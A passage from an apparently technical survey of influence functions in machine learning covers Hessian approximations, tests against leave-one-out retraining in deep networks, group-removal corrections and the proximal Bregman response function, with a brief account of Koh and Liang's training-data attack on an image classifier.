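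Lyu and colleagues propose multiplying both sides of Ht = v by the transpose of H. The new matrix, HᵀH, has no negative eigenvalues, so scaling alone is enough to make the recursion converge, but each step requires two matrix-vector products. Pearlmutter had already pointed out a drawback of this kind of reformulation: it squares the condition number. For the line with an intercept, it would rise from about 38 to about 1,480, and the recursion would need many more steps.

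### Damping

At a minimum of the training loss, the curvature can't be negative in any direction. But developers usually stop training a network before it reaches a minimum, so the curvature may be negative in some directions. For example, if the training loss for a single weight θ is ¼θ⁴ − ½θ², its curvature is 3θ² − 1. That is 2 at the minima, θ = 1 and θ = −1, but −0.25 at θ = 0.5.

If training stops at 0.5 and the gradient of the loss on z is 1, the formula gives a weight influence of −1/(−0.25), or +4. Giving z more weight would then appear to push θ in the direction that raises the loss on z. This is because the formula treats the loss as a quadratic and solves for the point where its gradient is zero, which is a maximum when the curvature is negative.

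Damping replaces H with H + λI, which adds λ to the curvature in every direction. Koh and Liang describe this as replacing the loss around the trained weights with a convex quadratic. The extra term penalizes the squared distance from the weights at which training stopped. The quadratic is convex only if λ exceeds the size of the most negative eigenvalue. In the example, λ = 0.5 raises the curvature to 0.25 and changes the influence from +4 to −4, which at least has the right sign.

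The choice of λ has little effect in directions with high curvature and a large effect in flat ones. With λ = 0.01, the inverse scales a direction with a curvature of 1 by 0.99 instead of 1, and a direction with a curvature of 0.001 by 91 instead of 1,000. Lyu and colleagues point out that one cannot know in advance how large the penalty must be for a given model.

Damping also produces an estimate when the Hessian is singular. In the version of the line with f(x) = (a + b)x, the data determine only the sum of the two weights. With λ = 0.01, the influence of (1, 2) is about 0.125 on each weight. The total of 0.249 is close to the 0.25 from the one-weight model, but the even split comes from the penalty, not the data. The penalty therefore changes what the estimate measures, which later researchers worked out in detail.

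Martens also recommends replacing the Hessian with the Gauss–Newton matrix. This is what the Hessian would be if the network's outputs were linear in the weights, so it includes only the curvature that comes from the loss as a function of those outputs. For the usual losses its eigenvalues are never negative, so any positive λ makes it invertible. In Martens's experiments, multiplying a vector by this matrix also took about half as much memory as multiplying it by the Hessian, and ran nearly twice as fast.

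### Later approximations of the curvature

Conjugate gradients and LiSSA must be rerun for every test point, whereas later methods fit an approximation of the curvature once and reuse it. Martens and Grosse (2015) introduced K-FAC, or Kronecker-factored approximate curvature, in *Optimizing Neural Networks with Kronecker-factored Approximate Curvature*. K-FAC ignores interactions between layers and approximates each layer's block of the curvature matrix by the Kronecker product of two small matrices, which contains every entry of one multiplied by every entry of the other. One describes how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, the block has a trillion entries, while the two factors have two million in total. Inverting the factors is enough to invert the block. EK-FAC, from *Fast Approximate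 Natural Gradient Descent in a Kronecker-factored Eigenbasis* (2018), keeps K-FAC's eigenvectors but re-estimates the curvature along each one from the gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024) introduced TrackStar in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*. TrackStar divides each entry of a gradient by its typical size during training, then compresses the gradient to 65,536 numbers by a random projection. It corrects the result with a matrix of the average products of these compressed gradients, used in place of the Hessian, and scales it to length one. The score for a training example is the dot product of its vector with the test example's vector.

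Because of the scaling to length one, a TrackStar score can rank training examples but doesn't predict how much the loss would change. In return, each training example needs only one stored vector for all future queries. Chang and colleagues used TrackStar to search a corpus of 160 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) for a model with 8 billion weights.

*Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* reports that EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster. It measured accuracy against a retrained model that stays close to the original, not against a model retrained from scratch. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compares EK-FAC with several methods, including conjugate gradients and LiSSA, on a small language model and finds that EK-FAC gives the best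 trade-off between accuracy and computation.

The eigenvalue correction may matter little. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) computed scores with K-FAC and EK-FAC on a GPT-2-type language model and found that the two ranked training sentences almost identically, with rank correlations of at least 0.97. How they compressed the gradients mattered much more. When they compressed the test gradients instead of the training gradients, the resulting rankings correlated with the other rankings at only 0.20 to 0.75, although this comparison covered just 16 pairs of test sentences for each grammatical phenomenon.

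### Checks against leave-one-out retraining

Koh and Liang first checked their estimates on logistic regression, where the assumptions hold. They trained the model to classify the ten MNIST digits, using 55,000 training images and a penalty on large weights. They then picked a test image the model misclassified and computed the influence of every training image on its loss. For each of the 500 images with the largest influence in either direction, they removed that image, retrained the model and measured the change in the test loss. The predicted and actual changes matched closely when they solved for s_test exactly with conjugate gradients.

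The stochastic recursion was also accurate with ten repeats of 5,000 steps. Those 50,000 draws were fewer than the number of training images, so the estimate didn't need every image. A single run of 5,000 steps was noisier but still identified the most influential images.

This was a favorable case because the loss is convex, there are seven training images for every model weight, and the penalty adds curvature that doesn't change when an image is removed. The check shows that extrapolating from an infinitesimal change in an image's weight to its full removal reduced accuracy only slightly here, as did replacing the exact solution with a sampled estimate.

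Their second check used a convolutional network, which applies the same small filters across an image. It had seven sets of convolutional layers but only 2,616 weights, and they trained it on a tenth of MNIST because repeated retraining took a lot of computation. The network had not converged after 500,000 steps, since another 500,000, each using the full training set, lowered the training loss from 0.14 to 0.12. The Hessian was not positive definite, so Koh and Liang added damping with λ = 0.01 and solved for s_test with conjugate gradients.

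They then removed each of the 100 most influential training images and continued training from the existing weights (a warm start) for 30,000 steps. The predicted and actual changes in the test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.86, where 1 means the points lie exactly on a rising straight line and 0 means there is no linear relation.

A correlation of 0.86 means a straight line accounts for about 74% of the variation in the actual changes. It doesn't show that the predictions were the right size, since doubling all of them wouldn't change the correlation. Choosing the 100 most influential images also leaves out those with predicted effects near zero, so getting the signs right among the rest can produce much of the correlation. The warm start keeps the retrained network near the original one, which favors a method based on the curvature there. The result is encouraging for a small network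 under these conditions, but later tests on deeper networks often found much weaker agreement.

The convolutional network used a smooth activation function, the hyperbolic tangent, so its loss had the second derivatives that the formula requires. Many networks use functions with a kink, such as the ReLU, which returns zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. Koh and Liang tested the effect of a kink on a simpler model, a linear support vector machine that distinguished handwritten 1s from 7s. Its loss on a training point is the hinge loss, max(0, 1 − s), where s is the model's score for the correct label. This loss falls in a straight line as s rises to 1, then stays at zero.

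The second derivative of the hinge loss is zero everywhere except at the kink, where it doesn't exist. With the derivatives at the kink set to zero, H contains only the curvature of the penalty on the weights. A point with a score of 0.99 then looks the same as one with a score of −5, although a slight increase in the score would reduce the first point's loss to zero. The influence function considerably overestimated the effects of removing points.

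Koh and Liang then replaced the hinge with the smooth function

t log(1 + exp((1 − s)/t)),

which approaches the hinge as t shrinks. They kept the trained weights and used the smooth version only to compute influence. At t = 0.001, its second derivative is 250 at s = 1 but only about 0.05 at s = 0.99, so it registers how close a point is to the kink. For the 100 most influential training images, the predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the actual changes after retraining on the original hinge loss. At t = 0.1 the correlation was still 0.91.

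Koh and Liang suggest that developers could train a model with kinks and smooth them only when computing influence. Their evidence comes from a linear model with a single kink in its loss, but a ReLU network has a kink at every unit in every layer.

### Applications

In the 2017 paper, Koh and Liang computed influence through all the weights of a deep network only for the small convolutional network, not in any of the applications. Two applications used logistic regression on tables of features. The image applications used either a support vector machine or the Inception network with only its top layer trained, which makes the trainable part a linear classifier.

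The two dog and fish classifiers both correctly classified a test image of a clownfish, but different training examples influenced their predictions. Koh and Liang looked at the two most helpful training images for each model and concluded that Inception had picked up the distinctive features of clownfish, whereas the support vector machine had matched images superficially. They did not retrain either model without these images, so the example illustrates a use of the method but doesn't test its accuracy.

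In the hospital application, Koh and Liang introduced a fault into the data and tried to trace it. They used logistic regression on 127 features of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict whether each patient would return to hospital within 30 days. The data contained 24 children under ten, three of whom had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the children who had not been readmitted, so three of the remaining four had been. The trained model wrongly classified many children in the test set.

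Koh and Liang found the cause by computing influence. The model's weights did not reveal it, because 14 other features had larger weights than the one that marks a patient as a child. For a randomly chosen child whom the model misclassified, the four children in the training set were each 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient. The child who had not been readmitted was helpful, and the other three were harmful. The formula for changes to a training input also showed that the feature marking a patient as a child accounted for much of this influence.

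The inverse Hessian helps explain the size of the gap. Only four training patients had this feature, so little else in the data constrained its weight, as with a word that occurs in a single email. A fault spread over thousands of ordinary patients would be harder to find in a ranked list.

Koh and Liang also used influence to find mislabeled emails among the 4,147 used to train a spam filter. They flipped the labels of a random 10% and simulated an expert who inspects emails in a given order and corrects any wrong labels. Without using the test set, they ranked the emails by each one's influence on its own loss, which estimates how much worse the model would fit that email if it were left out of training. Over 40 repetitions with different flipped labels, checking emails in this order restored test accuracy after fewer inspections than checking them in order of training loss or at random.

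The comparison with training loss is the informative one, because a mislabeled message usually has a high loss anyway. For logistic regression, the size of a point's influence on its own loss is its squared misfit times xᵀH⁻¹x, so it also depends on how unusual the message is. A wrong label can distort the model more on an unusual message than on a common type of message, where many correctly labeled neighbors offset the error.

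The last application was an attack on the training data. The Inception classifier of dogs and fish got 591 of 600 test images right. For each of these 591 separately, Koh and Liang looked for a change to the training images that would make the retrained model misclassify that test image. Changing one of the 1,800 training images was enough for 335 of them (57%), changing two was enough for 77%, and changing ten was enough for all but one. In another trial, they altered one training image and flipped the predictions on 16 of 30 photographs of the same dog.

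The altered images looked identical to the originals because their pixel values rounded to the same 8-bit numbers, so saving them in an ordinary 8-bit format would erase the attack. But the images had moved about as far in Inception's feature space as a typical training image lies from the center of its class, so a defender might detect them there. Koh and Liang also expected the attack to be harder with more training data. They retrained the top layer each time, so they measured the flipped predictions rather than estimating them. The results show that influence through a linear layer can identify changes that matter, but they don't show whether it could if the lower layers were also being trained.

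### Local changes

Koh and Liang end their paper by noting that influence functions measure only local changes, since the method depends on the model not changing much. They leave open how to answer larger questions, such as how all the patients from one hospital affect a model. Adding up the individual patients' influences ignores that removing some points makes others matter more.

The three-point example shows how large the error can be. The point (2, 3) has no influence on the weight, and removing (1, 2) is predicted to lower the weight by 0.083, so the predicted effect of removing both is also −0.083. But removing both leaves only (1, 1), and the weight falls from 1.5 to 1, a change of −0.5. The point (2, 3) had no influence while the line passed through it, but it would have kept the weight from falling as far once (1, 2) was gone.

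## Tests against retraining in deep networks

Koh and Liang tested influence through all the weights of a deep network only once, on a network with 2,616 weights, where the estimates had a correlation of 0.86 with retraining. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, repeated the comparison on networks with a few dozen to about 25 million weights. The estimates agreed well with retraining for some small, shallow networks and often poorly for larger ones.

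Researchers have used the word "fragile" for three problems. Influence estimates can differ from the results of retraining. Their accuracy can depend heavily on settings such as the penalty on large weights. And a tiny change to a test input can produce a different list of influential training points, even if each list is correct for its input.

### A network small enough for the exact Hessian

Basu and colleagues trained networks on the Iris data set, which gives four measurements for each of 150 flowers from three species. The networks were small enough for them to compute and invert the exact Hessian, so an approximate solver could not be the source of any error. For the test flower with the highest loss, they removed each of the most influential sixth of the training points in turn. After each removal, they continued training from the existing weights (a warm start) for 7,500 steps, compared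 with 60,000 in the original run.

They compared the predicted and actual changes in the test loss mainly by Spearman's rank correlation, which depends only on the order of the values. It is 1 if the predicted and actual changes rank the training points in the same order, and close to 0 if the two orders are unrelated. For a network with one hidden layer of five units, the rank correlation was 0.97 with weight decay and 0.51 without.

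Weight decay penalizes the sum of the squared weights, which adds curvature in every direction. Without it, the Hessian was singular, so Basu and colleagues added damping of 0.001 to invert it. Weight decay is part of the loss minimized in both the original training and the retraining, but damping adds curvature only to the estimate. The damped estimate therefore includes a penalty that the retraining leaves out. The predicted changes in the weights were also much further from the actual changes without weight decay than with it.

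The influence estimates became less accurate as the networks grew. Widening the hidden layer from 8 units to 50 lowered their rank correlation with the retraining results from 0.82 to 0.56, and increasing the depth to eight layers also lowered it considerably.

### Larger image networks

Basu and colleagues next used a small convolutional network much like Koh and Liang's, again trained on a tenth of MNIST. With weight decay, the estimates for the 100 most influential training images agreed well with retraining, as they had for Koh and Liang in 2017. But the rank correlation ranged from 0.38 to 0.92 depending on the test image. It also dropped sharply when they instead tested 100 training images from around the 30th percentile of the influence scores. Without weight decay, the estimates were poor for both sets of training images.

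The drop at the 30th percentile matters because most published checks cover only the top of the list. *Understanding Data Influence with Differential Approximation*, a 2025 paper, still compares its estimates with retraining on the 30 most influential points. Images further down the list have smaller and more similar effects, so the same amount of retraining noise can change their order. A good result at the top therefore supports using the method to find a few important images, but not to rank the whole training set.

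For larger networks, Basu and colleagues used the full MNIST data and CIFAR-10, a set of small color photographs in ten classes. For each network, they picked the test image with the highest loss and one with the median loss. For each test image, they removed the 40 most influential training images one at a time, and each time continued training for 6% of the original number of steps. The table gives some of their results. LeNet is an early convolutional network with about 44,000 weights, and ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 are much deeper, with 18 and 50 layers. The first number in each cell is the Pearson correlation and the second is the rank correlation.

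| Network and data | Highest-loss image, weight decay | Median-loss image, weight decay | Highest-loss image, no weight decay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small CNN, MNIST | 0.95 / 0.87 | 0.92 / 0.82 | 0.41 / 0.35 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 0.83 / 0.51 | 0.28 / 0.29 | 0.18 / 0.12 |
| ResNet-50, MNIST | 0.24 / 0.22 | 0.29 / 0.19 | 0.08 / 0.13 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 0.81 / 0.69 | 0.45 / 0.46 | 0.19 / 0.09 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 0.64 / 0.42 | 0.25 / 0.26 | 0.72 / 0.69 |
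| ResNet-50, CIFAR-10 | 0.46 / 0.36 | 0.24 / 0.09 | 0.32 / 0.14 |

With only 40 training images per cell, two unrelated lists would often have a correlation of 0.16 or −0.16. Chance could therefore explain a difference such as 0.24 against 0.29, but the difference between 0.95 for the small network and 0.24 for ResNet-50 is far too large for that.

The correlation depended strongly on the test image. For LeNet on MNIST, the Pearson correlation was 0.83 for the image with the highest loss and 0.28 for the image with median loss. This is probably because the loss gradient is small for an image the network already classifies confidently. Removing a training image then hardly changes the test loss, and noise makes up more of the measured change.

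Weight decay did not always help. On CIFAR-10, it lowered the correlation for the highest-loss image in three of the five networks, including ResNet-18. Basu and colleagues suggest that different networks may need different amounts of weight decay. The choice of optimizer also mattered. When they trained LeNet on MNIST with four optimizers, the rank correlation averaged 0.56, with a spread of 0.11.

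The estimates were worse on harder data. For a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the rank correlation was 0.11 when the researchers pooled several test images. They also trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, which has about 1.2 million training images, and chose two test images at random, a kit fox and a Gila monster. For each test image, they removed the 50 most influential training images, one at a time, and trained for two more epochs (passes through the data), about 5% of the original training. All the correlations were below 0.15.

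Even so, many of the training images at the top of the ImageNet lists looked sensible. The list for the kit fox included a red wolf, a basenji and a dingo, but also an iguana and an African elephant. A list that looks reasonable is therefore weak evidence that removing those images would change the prediction.

### Possible causes

Basu and colleagues propose several causes, and their experiments separate them only in part.

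One explanation for the poor estimates is Taylor error, which comes from extrapolating in a straight line from the trained weights when the true path curves. The Iris results support this explanation, because the estimates were poor even with the exact Hessian. Basu and colleagues compared the predicted and actual sizes of the weight changes and found that the agreement weakened with depth, especially beyond five layers.

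They connect this error to curvature. The largest eigenvalue of the Hessian rose steadily as they added layers. In one of the deeper networks, increasing the weight decay from 0.03 to 0.075 lowered the curvature and raised the rank correlation from 0.47 to 0.72.

High curvature alone does not make the estimate wrong, though. If the loss were exactly quadratic, higher curvature would only shorten the step. The estimate goes wrong if the curvature changes between the original and retrained weights, or if the removed point contributed much of it. *On the Accuracy of Influence Functions for Measuring Group Effects* (Koh, Ang and colleagues, 2019) proves bounds for convex models that reflect this. One part of the error can grow with how fast the Hessian changes as the weights move, and another with the ratio of the highest curvature to the penalty on large weights. The highest eigenvalue alone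 is therefore a rough guide at best, and more weight decay could improve the estimates even if the curvature of the loss on the data stayed the same.

The solver adds a separate error. On Iris, replacing the exact inverse Hessian with the stochastic recursion lowered the rank correlation only slightly, though more for deeper networks. *Faithful and Fast Influence Function via Advanced Sampling* (2025) also describes the recursion as prone to inaccurate estimates. A better solver would remove this error, but not the disagreement with retraining that remained when the exact Hessian was used.

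The retraining results can also be unreliable. To check this on ImageNet, Basu and colleagues continued training the ResNet-50 for two epochs without removing any images. The loss fell by 0.68 on one of the two test images and rose by 0.07 on the other. Changes of this size could hide the effect of removing one image in 1.2 million, so the low ImageNet correlations are weak evidence that the influence estimates were wrong. Basu and colleagues suggest removing groups of images instead, because a group should have a larger effect.

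### Repeating the Iris experiment

*Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions* (Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues, 2023) questioned the evidence on the effects of width and depth. Basu and colleagues had reported no statistical test of either effect, and the Iris comparisons used at most 25 training points. With so few points, a rank correlation of 0.56 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.2 to 0.8, so a single drop from 0.82 to 0.56 could be largely due to chance.

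Epifano and colleagues trained networks of each size 50 times. They varied the width of networks with one hidden layer and the depth of networks with five units per layer. Neither width nor depth had a significant effect on the rank correlation in an analysis of variance, which tests whether averages differ by more than chance would explain. Weight decay improved the estimates. Bayesian networks, which learn a distribution for each weight instead of a single value, gave the best results in almost all cases.

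The repetition makes this a stronger test of whether the result arose by chance, but the experiment differed in two ways. Epifano and colleagues computed influence only through the last layer's weights and retrained only that layer after removing a point. With the lower layers fixed, an ordinary classifier reduces to logistic regression on fixed features, so its loss is convex however many layers lie below. They also removed the 40 training points with the highest loss, not the most influential ones. Their result therefore doesn't rule out an effect of depth when all the weights can change.

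The two papers also appear to conflict on curvature, but the later one reports its result inconsistently. Epifano and colleagues write in the text that the highest eigenvalue rose significantly with width and depth, which would match the 2020 finding, but their figure caption reports no significant difference. If the text is right, curvature rose without any measurable loss of accuracy, so it can't be the whole explanation.

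The results on larger data sets were much closer to those of Basu and colleagues. Epifano and colleagues trained a small fully connected network, LeNet, and the deeper convolutional network VGG13 on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They used weight decay and repeated each experiment ten times. The influence estimates had a significant rank correlation with the results of retraining only for the small network on MNIST.

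Epifano and colleagues blame the validation procedure. During retraining on Iris, the test loss settled smoothly to a new value. On MNIST it jumped sharply, which they interpret as the network leaving the minimum it had reached. The influence formula describes how that minimum moves, so it can't predict a jump to another one. Basu and colleagues had defended the warm start, in which retraining begins from the trained weights, by comparing it with training from scratch. They found that the two methods produced similar weights and similar correlations with the influence estimates. Epifano and colleagues reply that nobody has shown this to hold for large data sets.

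They also object to rank correlation. It was about 0.85 in two of their examples, one on Iris and one on MNIST, but the predicted changes closely followed the actual ones, apart from scale, only on Iris. The warning against relying on one number is fair, but it also applies to high rank correlations, which can make poor estimates look good.

Removing one point corresponds to an ε of about −0.0067 on Iris and about −0.000017 on MNIST. Epifano and colleagues also suggest that a first-order estimate may lack the resolution to predict such small effects, and they recommend higher-order terms. But a first-order estimate should become more accurate as ε shrinks. The actual effect is hard to measure because retraining noise does not shrink with ε, and higher-order terms would not reduce that noise.

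The two papers agree that weight decay helps on Iris and that estimates for larger networks usually fail to match warm-start retraining. They disagree about whether width and depth cause the mismatch and about what it means. Epifano and colleagues conclude that, because the tests are so flawed, there is no evidence that the explanations are inaccurate, but by the same reasoning the tests can't show that they are accurate.

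### Width and depth in a 2025 test

The experiments from 2020 and 2023 mostly compared one retrained network with one original. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, averaged over many training runs. They used small fully connected networks and 1,797 images of handwritten digits, each 8 by 8 pixels. They drew 100 random subsets containing half of the training images and trained 50 networks with different random seeds on each, about 5,000 training runs for every setting. They computed the rank correlation between the predicted effects of the subsets and the actual effects, averaged over the seeds.

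Accuracy fell as depth rose from one hidden layer to four and then eight, both with the Hessian itself and with every approximation of it. Changing the width from 32 to 128 units made much less difference. The depth result supports Basu and colleagues. The width result is closer to that of Epifano and colleagues, although the two studies used different networks and measured different quantities.

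Hong and colleagues also found that longer training improved the estimates up to a point, as one would expect, since the formula assumes that training has reached a minimum. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) names two large sources of disagreement with retraining, incomplete training and the assumption that retraining starts from the existing weights. According to the same paper, influence functions approximate the proximal Bregman response function rather than the result of retraining without the training point. That function keeps the new network close to the old one.

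Closer approximations to the Hessian generally gave more accurate estimates. The Hessian did about as well as the Gauss–Newton matrix or better. The Gauss–Newton matrix restricted to separate layers, EK-FAC and K-FAC followed in that order. Replacing EK-FAC with K-FAC accounted for 35% to 70% of the total approximation error, depending on the setting. Sindlinger and colleagues, by contrast, write that correcting K-FAC's eigenvalues did not clearly improve attribution in their language models, where they applied K-FAC to compressed gradients.

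Instead of using damping, Hong and colleagues discarded directions whose curvature was below 0.0001 in absolute value, and they didn't test other thresholds. Their networks were also tiny by 2025 standards. The results show that depth can reduce accuracy even after averaging away much of the randomness of training, but they don't show how accurate the estimates would be for a large modern network.

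### Small changes to the test input

In *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017) asked whether two nearly identical test images with the same predicted label would have the same influential training images. They did not compare influence estimates with retraining.

They used the Inception network with everything but its last layer frozen, as Koh and Liang had when classifying dogs and fish. They trained the last layer on 1,000 photographs to distinguish roses from sunflowers, and the network classified 97.5% of the validation images correctly. For a given test image, they found the three most influential training images and computed how each pixel of the test image affected the influence of those three. They then changed the value of every pixel slightly in the direction that would reduce that influence.

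Across 200 test images, changing each pixel value by at most 8 left, on average, only two of the five most influential training images in the top five. The influence scores before and after the change were essentially uncorrelated. Random changes of about 10 had a much milder effect, leaving a rank correlation of about 0.8.

The formula for logistic regression shows how this can happen. The ranking of the training images depends on x_testᵀH⁻¹x, where x and x_test are now the features that the frozen layers compute. The inverse Hessian magnifies differences along directions of low curvature. In the earlier two-pixel example, where H has 1 on its diagonal and 0.8 elsewhere, H⁻¹x for the training image was about (2.33, −1.67). A test image of (0.5, 0.8) gives −0.17, while (0.6, 0.8) gives +0.07, so brightening the first pixel by 0.1 turns a harmful training image into a helpful one.

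The two images are different inputs, so the method can be right about both, and Ghorbani and colleagues do not conclude that interpretation methods of this kind are broken. Retraining might confirm both lists, since only the last layer is trained here and influence functions tend to work well for such models. The practical problem arises when a user reads the list as the reason for a prediction, because a change too small to see can produce a different list and so a different reason.

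### Removing groups of points

Removing a group of training points has a larger effect than removing one, so retraining noise matters less. But it also moves the model further from the trained weights. The usual estimate adds up the influences of the group's members, which extends the same linear approximation over a larger change.

Koh and colleagues tested this sum on logistic regression with a penalty on large weights. They used five data sets, including the hospital, spam, dog and fish, and MNIST data from the 2017 paper. For each data set, they built 1,700 groups containing between 0.25% and 25% of the training points. Some groups were random, but most contained similar points or points with a large influence on the same test point, because removing such groups should change the model most.

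The rank correlation between predicted and actual effects was between 0.89 and 0.99, but the predicted sizes were often badly wrong. The predicted effects usually had the right sign and were too small, except for groups whose removal was predicted to lower the test loss. The sum was therefore much better for ranking groups than for estimating how much the model's prediction would change.

As with single points, the predicted effects of removing a group are too small because the influence formula uses the Hessian of all the training points. A Newton step uses the Hessian of only the remaining points, and Koh and colleagues found it very accurate on most of their data. For k identical copies of a point with leverage h, the Newton step's estimate of the change in a prediction is the summed influence divided by 1 − kh.

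Because of this correction, summed influence can rank groups in the wrong order. For example, suppose groups A and B each contain ten identical training points. If each point in A has a leverage of 0.01, the divisor is 0.9, and a predicted effect of 2 becomes about 2.2. If each point in B has a leverage of 0.09, the divisor is 0.1, and a predicted effect of 1 becomes 10. The summed influence ranks A above B, but B has the larger effect. Koh and colleagues built artificial datasets with this kind of failure, and others on which the influence and the Newton step had opposite signs. They could not fully explain why influence worked so much better on real data.

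They also tested naturally occurring groups, using a data set of sentence pairs grouped by the crowdworker who wrote them. The rank correlation between the influence estimates and the results of retraining was between 0.77 and 0.86, depending on the genre of the text. The number of examples a worker wrote did not predict the worker's influence on test performance.

The Newton step takes more computation, because each new group needs its own inverse Hessian. It also can't add up the effects of individual points, as Rubinstein and Hopkins note. *On the Accuracy of Newton Step and Influence Function Data Attributions* (2025) shows that, under its assumptions, the Newton step's average error in the weights after removing k of n points at random is of order kd/n², up to logarithmic factors, where d is the number of weights. Doubling the training set while removing the same number of points should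 therefore cut the error to about a quarter.

Basu, You and Feizi (2020), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, added the second-order term to the expansion of the model's weights. They also increased the weight on each remaining training point as the weight on the removed group fell, so that the total stayed constant. If p is the fraction of points removed, this reweighting divides the first-order estimate by 1 − p. The second-order term depends on how the average Hessian of the group differs from that of the whole training set.

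In the three-point example, removing both (1, 2) and (2, 3) lowers the weight by 0.5, but the summed prediction is a drop of 0.083. With p = 2/3, the rescaled first-order estimate is −0.25. Adding the second-order term of −0.125 gives −0.375, which is much closer to the actual change of −0.5 but still too small in magnitude.

On logistic regression, the correction helped most with large groups. When Basu, You and Feizi removed half of the MNIST training images, the correction improved the correlation with retraining by more than 55%. It helped less with small random groups, whose removal hardly changes the model. It helped with groups of images from the same class even when the groups were small.

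Neither estimate worked well for neural networks, even though removing groups may make the effect easier to measure. On a network with two hidden layers trained on MNIST, both estimates were too low and did not correlate significantly with the results of retraining, although the second-order estimate was marginally better. In preliminary tests of the summed influences on ResNet-18, Basu, Pope and Feizi found correlations between 0.01 and 0.21 on MNIST and between 0.01 and 0.18 on CIFAR-100.

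More recent results are mixed. Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, removed groups of similar examples and retrained from scratch on six combinations of data and model, from logistic regression to ResNet-9, a small residual network. The rank correlation between summed influences and the retraining results ranged from strong on MNIST to almost zero on the hardest combinations. Adding the second-order term of Basu, You and Feizi gave unstable results. Heo and colleagues suggest this is because a neural network's trained weights may not change smoothly as the weight on the data changes.

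Their own correction leaves the predicted change in the weights alone and includes the curvature of the test loss. If removing the group changes the weights by Δ, the estimate becomes

∇L(z_test, θ̂)ᵀΔ + ½ΔᵀH_test Δ,

where H_test is the Hessian of the test loss. The second term contains a contribution from every pair of points in the group. For similar examples with the same label it is usually positive, so it reduces the predicted benefit of removing many near-copies of a harmful example. This estimate had the highest rank correlation in all six settings, with an improvement of up to 0.67 over summed influences.

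The correction can't fix an error in Δ itself. For the test point (4, 7), removing (1, 2) raises the loss by 0.48. The first-order estimate is 0.33, and the new term raises it to 0.39. Removing both (1, 2) and (2, 3) raises the loss by 4.0, but the estimate stays at 0.39 because the influence of (2, 3) on the weight is zero.

An accurate estimate of a group's total effect can hide differences among its members. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) points out that the standard estimate reduces all the members' responses to a single average. In the three-point example, the formula correctly predicts that removing (1, 1) and (1, 2) together will leave the weight at 1.5, but removing (1, 1) alone raises the weight by 0.1, and removing (1, 2) alone lowers it by 0.1.

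## The question the estimates answer in a deep network

Basu and colleagues judged influence estimates by how well they matched retraining and concluded that the estimates are fragile in deep networks. In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?* (2022), Bae, Ng and colleagues argue that most of the mismatch comes from comparing the estimates with the wrong quantity. The estimated changes in test loss had a Pearson correlation of 0.999 with the changes after leave-one-out retraining in logistic regression, but 0.03 in a multilayer perceptron, a plain network of fully connected layers. The perceptron's estimates did have a correlation of 0.97 with what Bae and colleagues call the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), the set of weights obtained by raising the loss on one training point while keeping the other predictions and the weights close to those of the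 trained network.

"If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?" locates the mismatch between retraining and the computed estimate by moving from one to the other in five steps and measuring how far the network's outputs shift at each. The steps are a warm start, damping, unfinished training, linearization and an inexact solver.

### From retraining to the PBRF

A cold start retrains the network from its initial weights, while a warm start continues from the trained ones. If the training loss has a single minimum, both reach it. When a network has more weights than training points, the loss usually has many minima, and the one that training reaches depends on where it starts.

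Suppose a model f(x) = ax₁ + bx₂ has two training points, with inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) and a label of 1 for both. Training from a = b = 0 ends at a = b = 1. If we remove the second point and retrain from a cold start, b stays at 0 because the remaining point doesn't affect it, so the model predicts 0 for the removed input. From a warm start, b stays at 1 for the same reason, and the model still predicts 1. An influence function describes small movements around the trained weights, so the warm start is the more natural comparison.

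With damping, the formula gives the rate of change of the weights when the training loss includes an extra term, (λ/2)‖θ − θ̂‖², that pulls them towards their trained values. In the fully trained three-point example, removing (1, 2) moves θ from 1.5 to 1.4. With λ = 5/3, which equals the curvature of the remaining loss, θ moves only halfway, to 1.45. Bae and colleagues compare this pull to stopping the retraining early, because a few steps of gradient descent also leave the weights near their starting values.

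Unfinished training causes a different problem. If a network hasn't reached a minimum, further training without z moves the weights partly because z is missing and partly because training has resumed. Bae and colleagues regard the effect of resumed training as a nuisance. They remove it by replacing the training loss with one that the current weights, θₛ, already minimize. The PBRF is the θ that minimizes

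(1/n) Σ Dᵢ(f(xᵢ, θ), f(xᵢ, θₛ)) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θₛ‖².

The loss on z has a minus sign, so this term pushes the weights towards a worse fit to z, and removing z corresponds to ε = 1/n here. The last term is the pull from damping.

The first term limits changes to the predictions on the training set. Each Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence. If we plot the loss on a training point against the network's output and draw the tangent at the current output, the divergence is the height of the loss curve above that tangent at the new output. It is zero when the output stays the same. If the loss is convex in the output, as squared error and cross-entropy (the usual loss for classifiers) are, the curve never falls below the tangent, so the divergence is never negative.

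For half the squared error, the divergence is half the squared change in the output, which does not depend on the label. For cross-entropy, it is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the old and new predicted probabilities, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. In both cases, minimizing the divergence means training the network on its own current predictions instead of the original labels. Even moving a prediction closer to the true label therefore increases the divergence, so the PBRF objective does not reward finishing the original training.

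### The three-point example stopped early

Suppose training in the three-point example stops at θ = 1.0 instead of 1.5. Retraining to convergence without (1, 2) moves θ to 1.4, but retraining with all three points would move it to 1.5. So resuming training raises θ by 0.5, and removing (1, 2) lowers it by 0.1.

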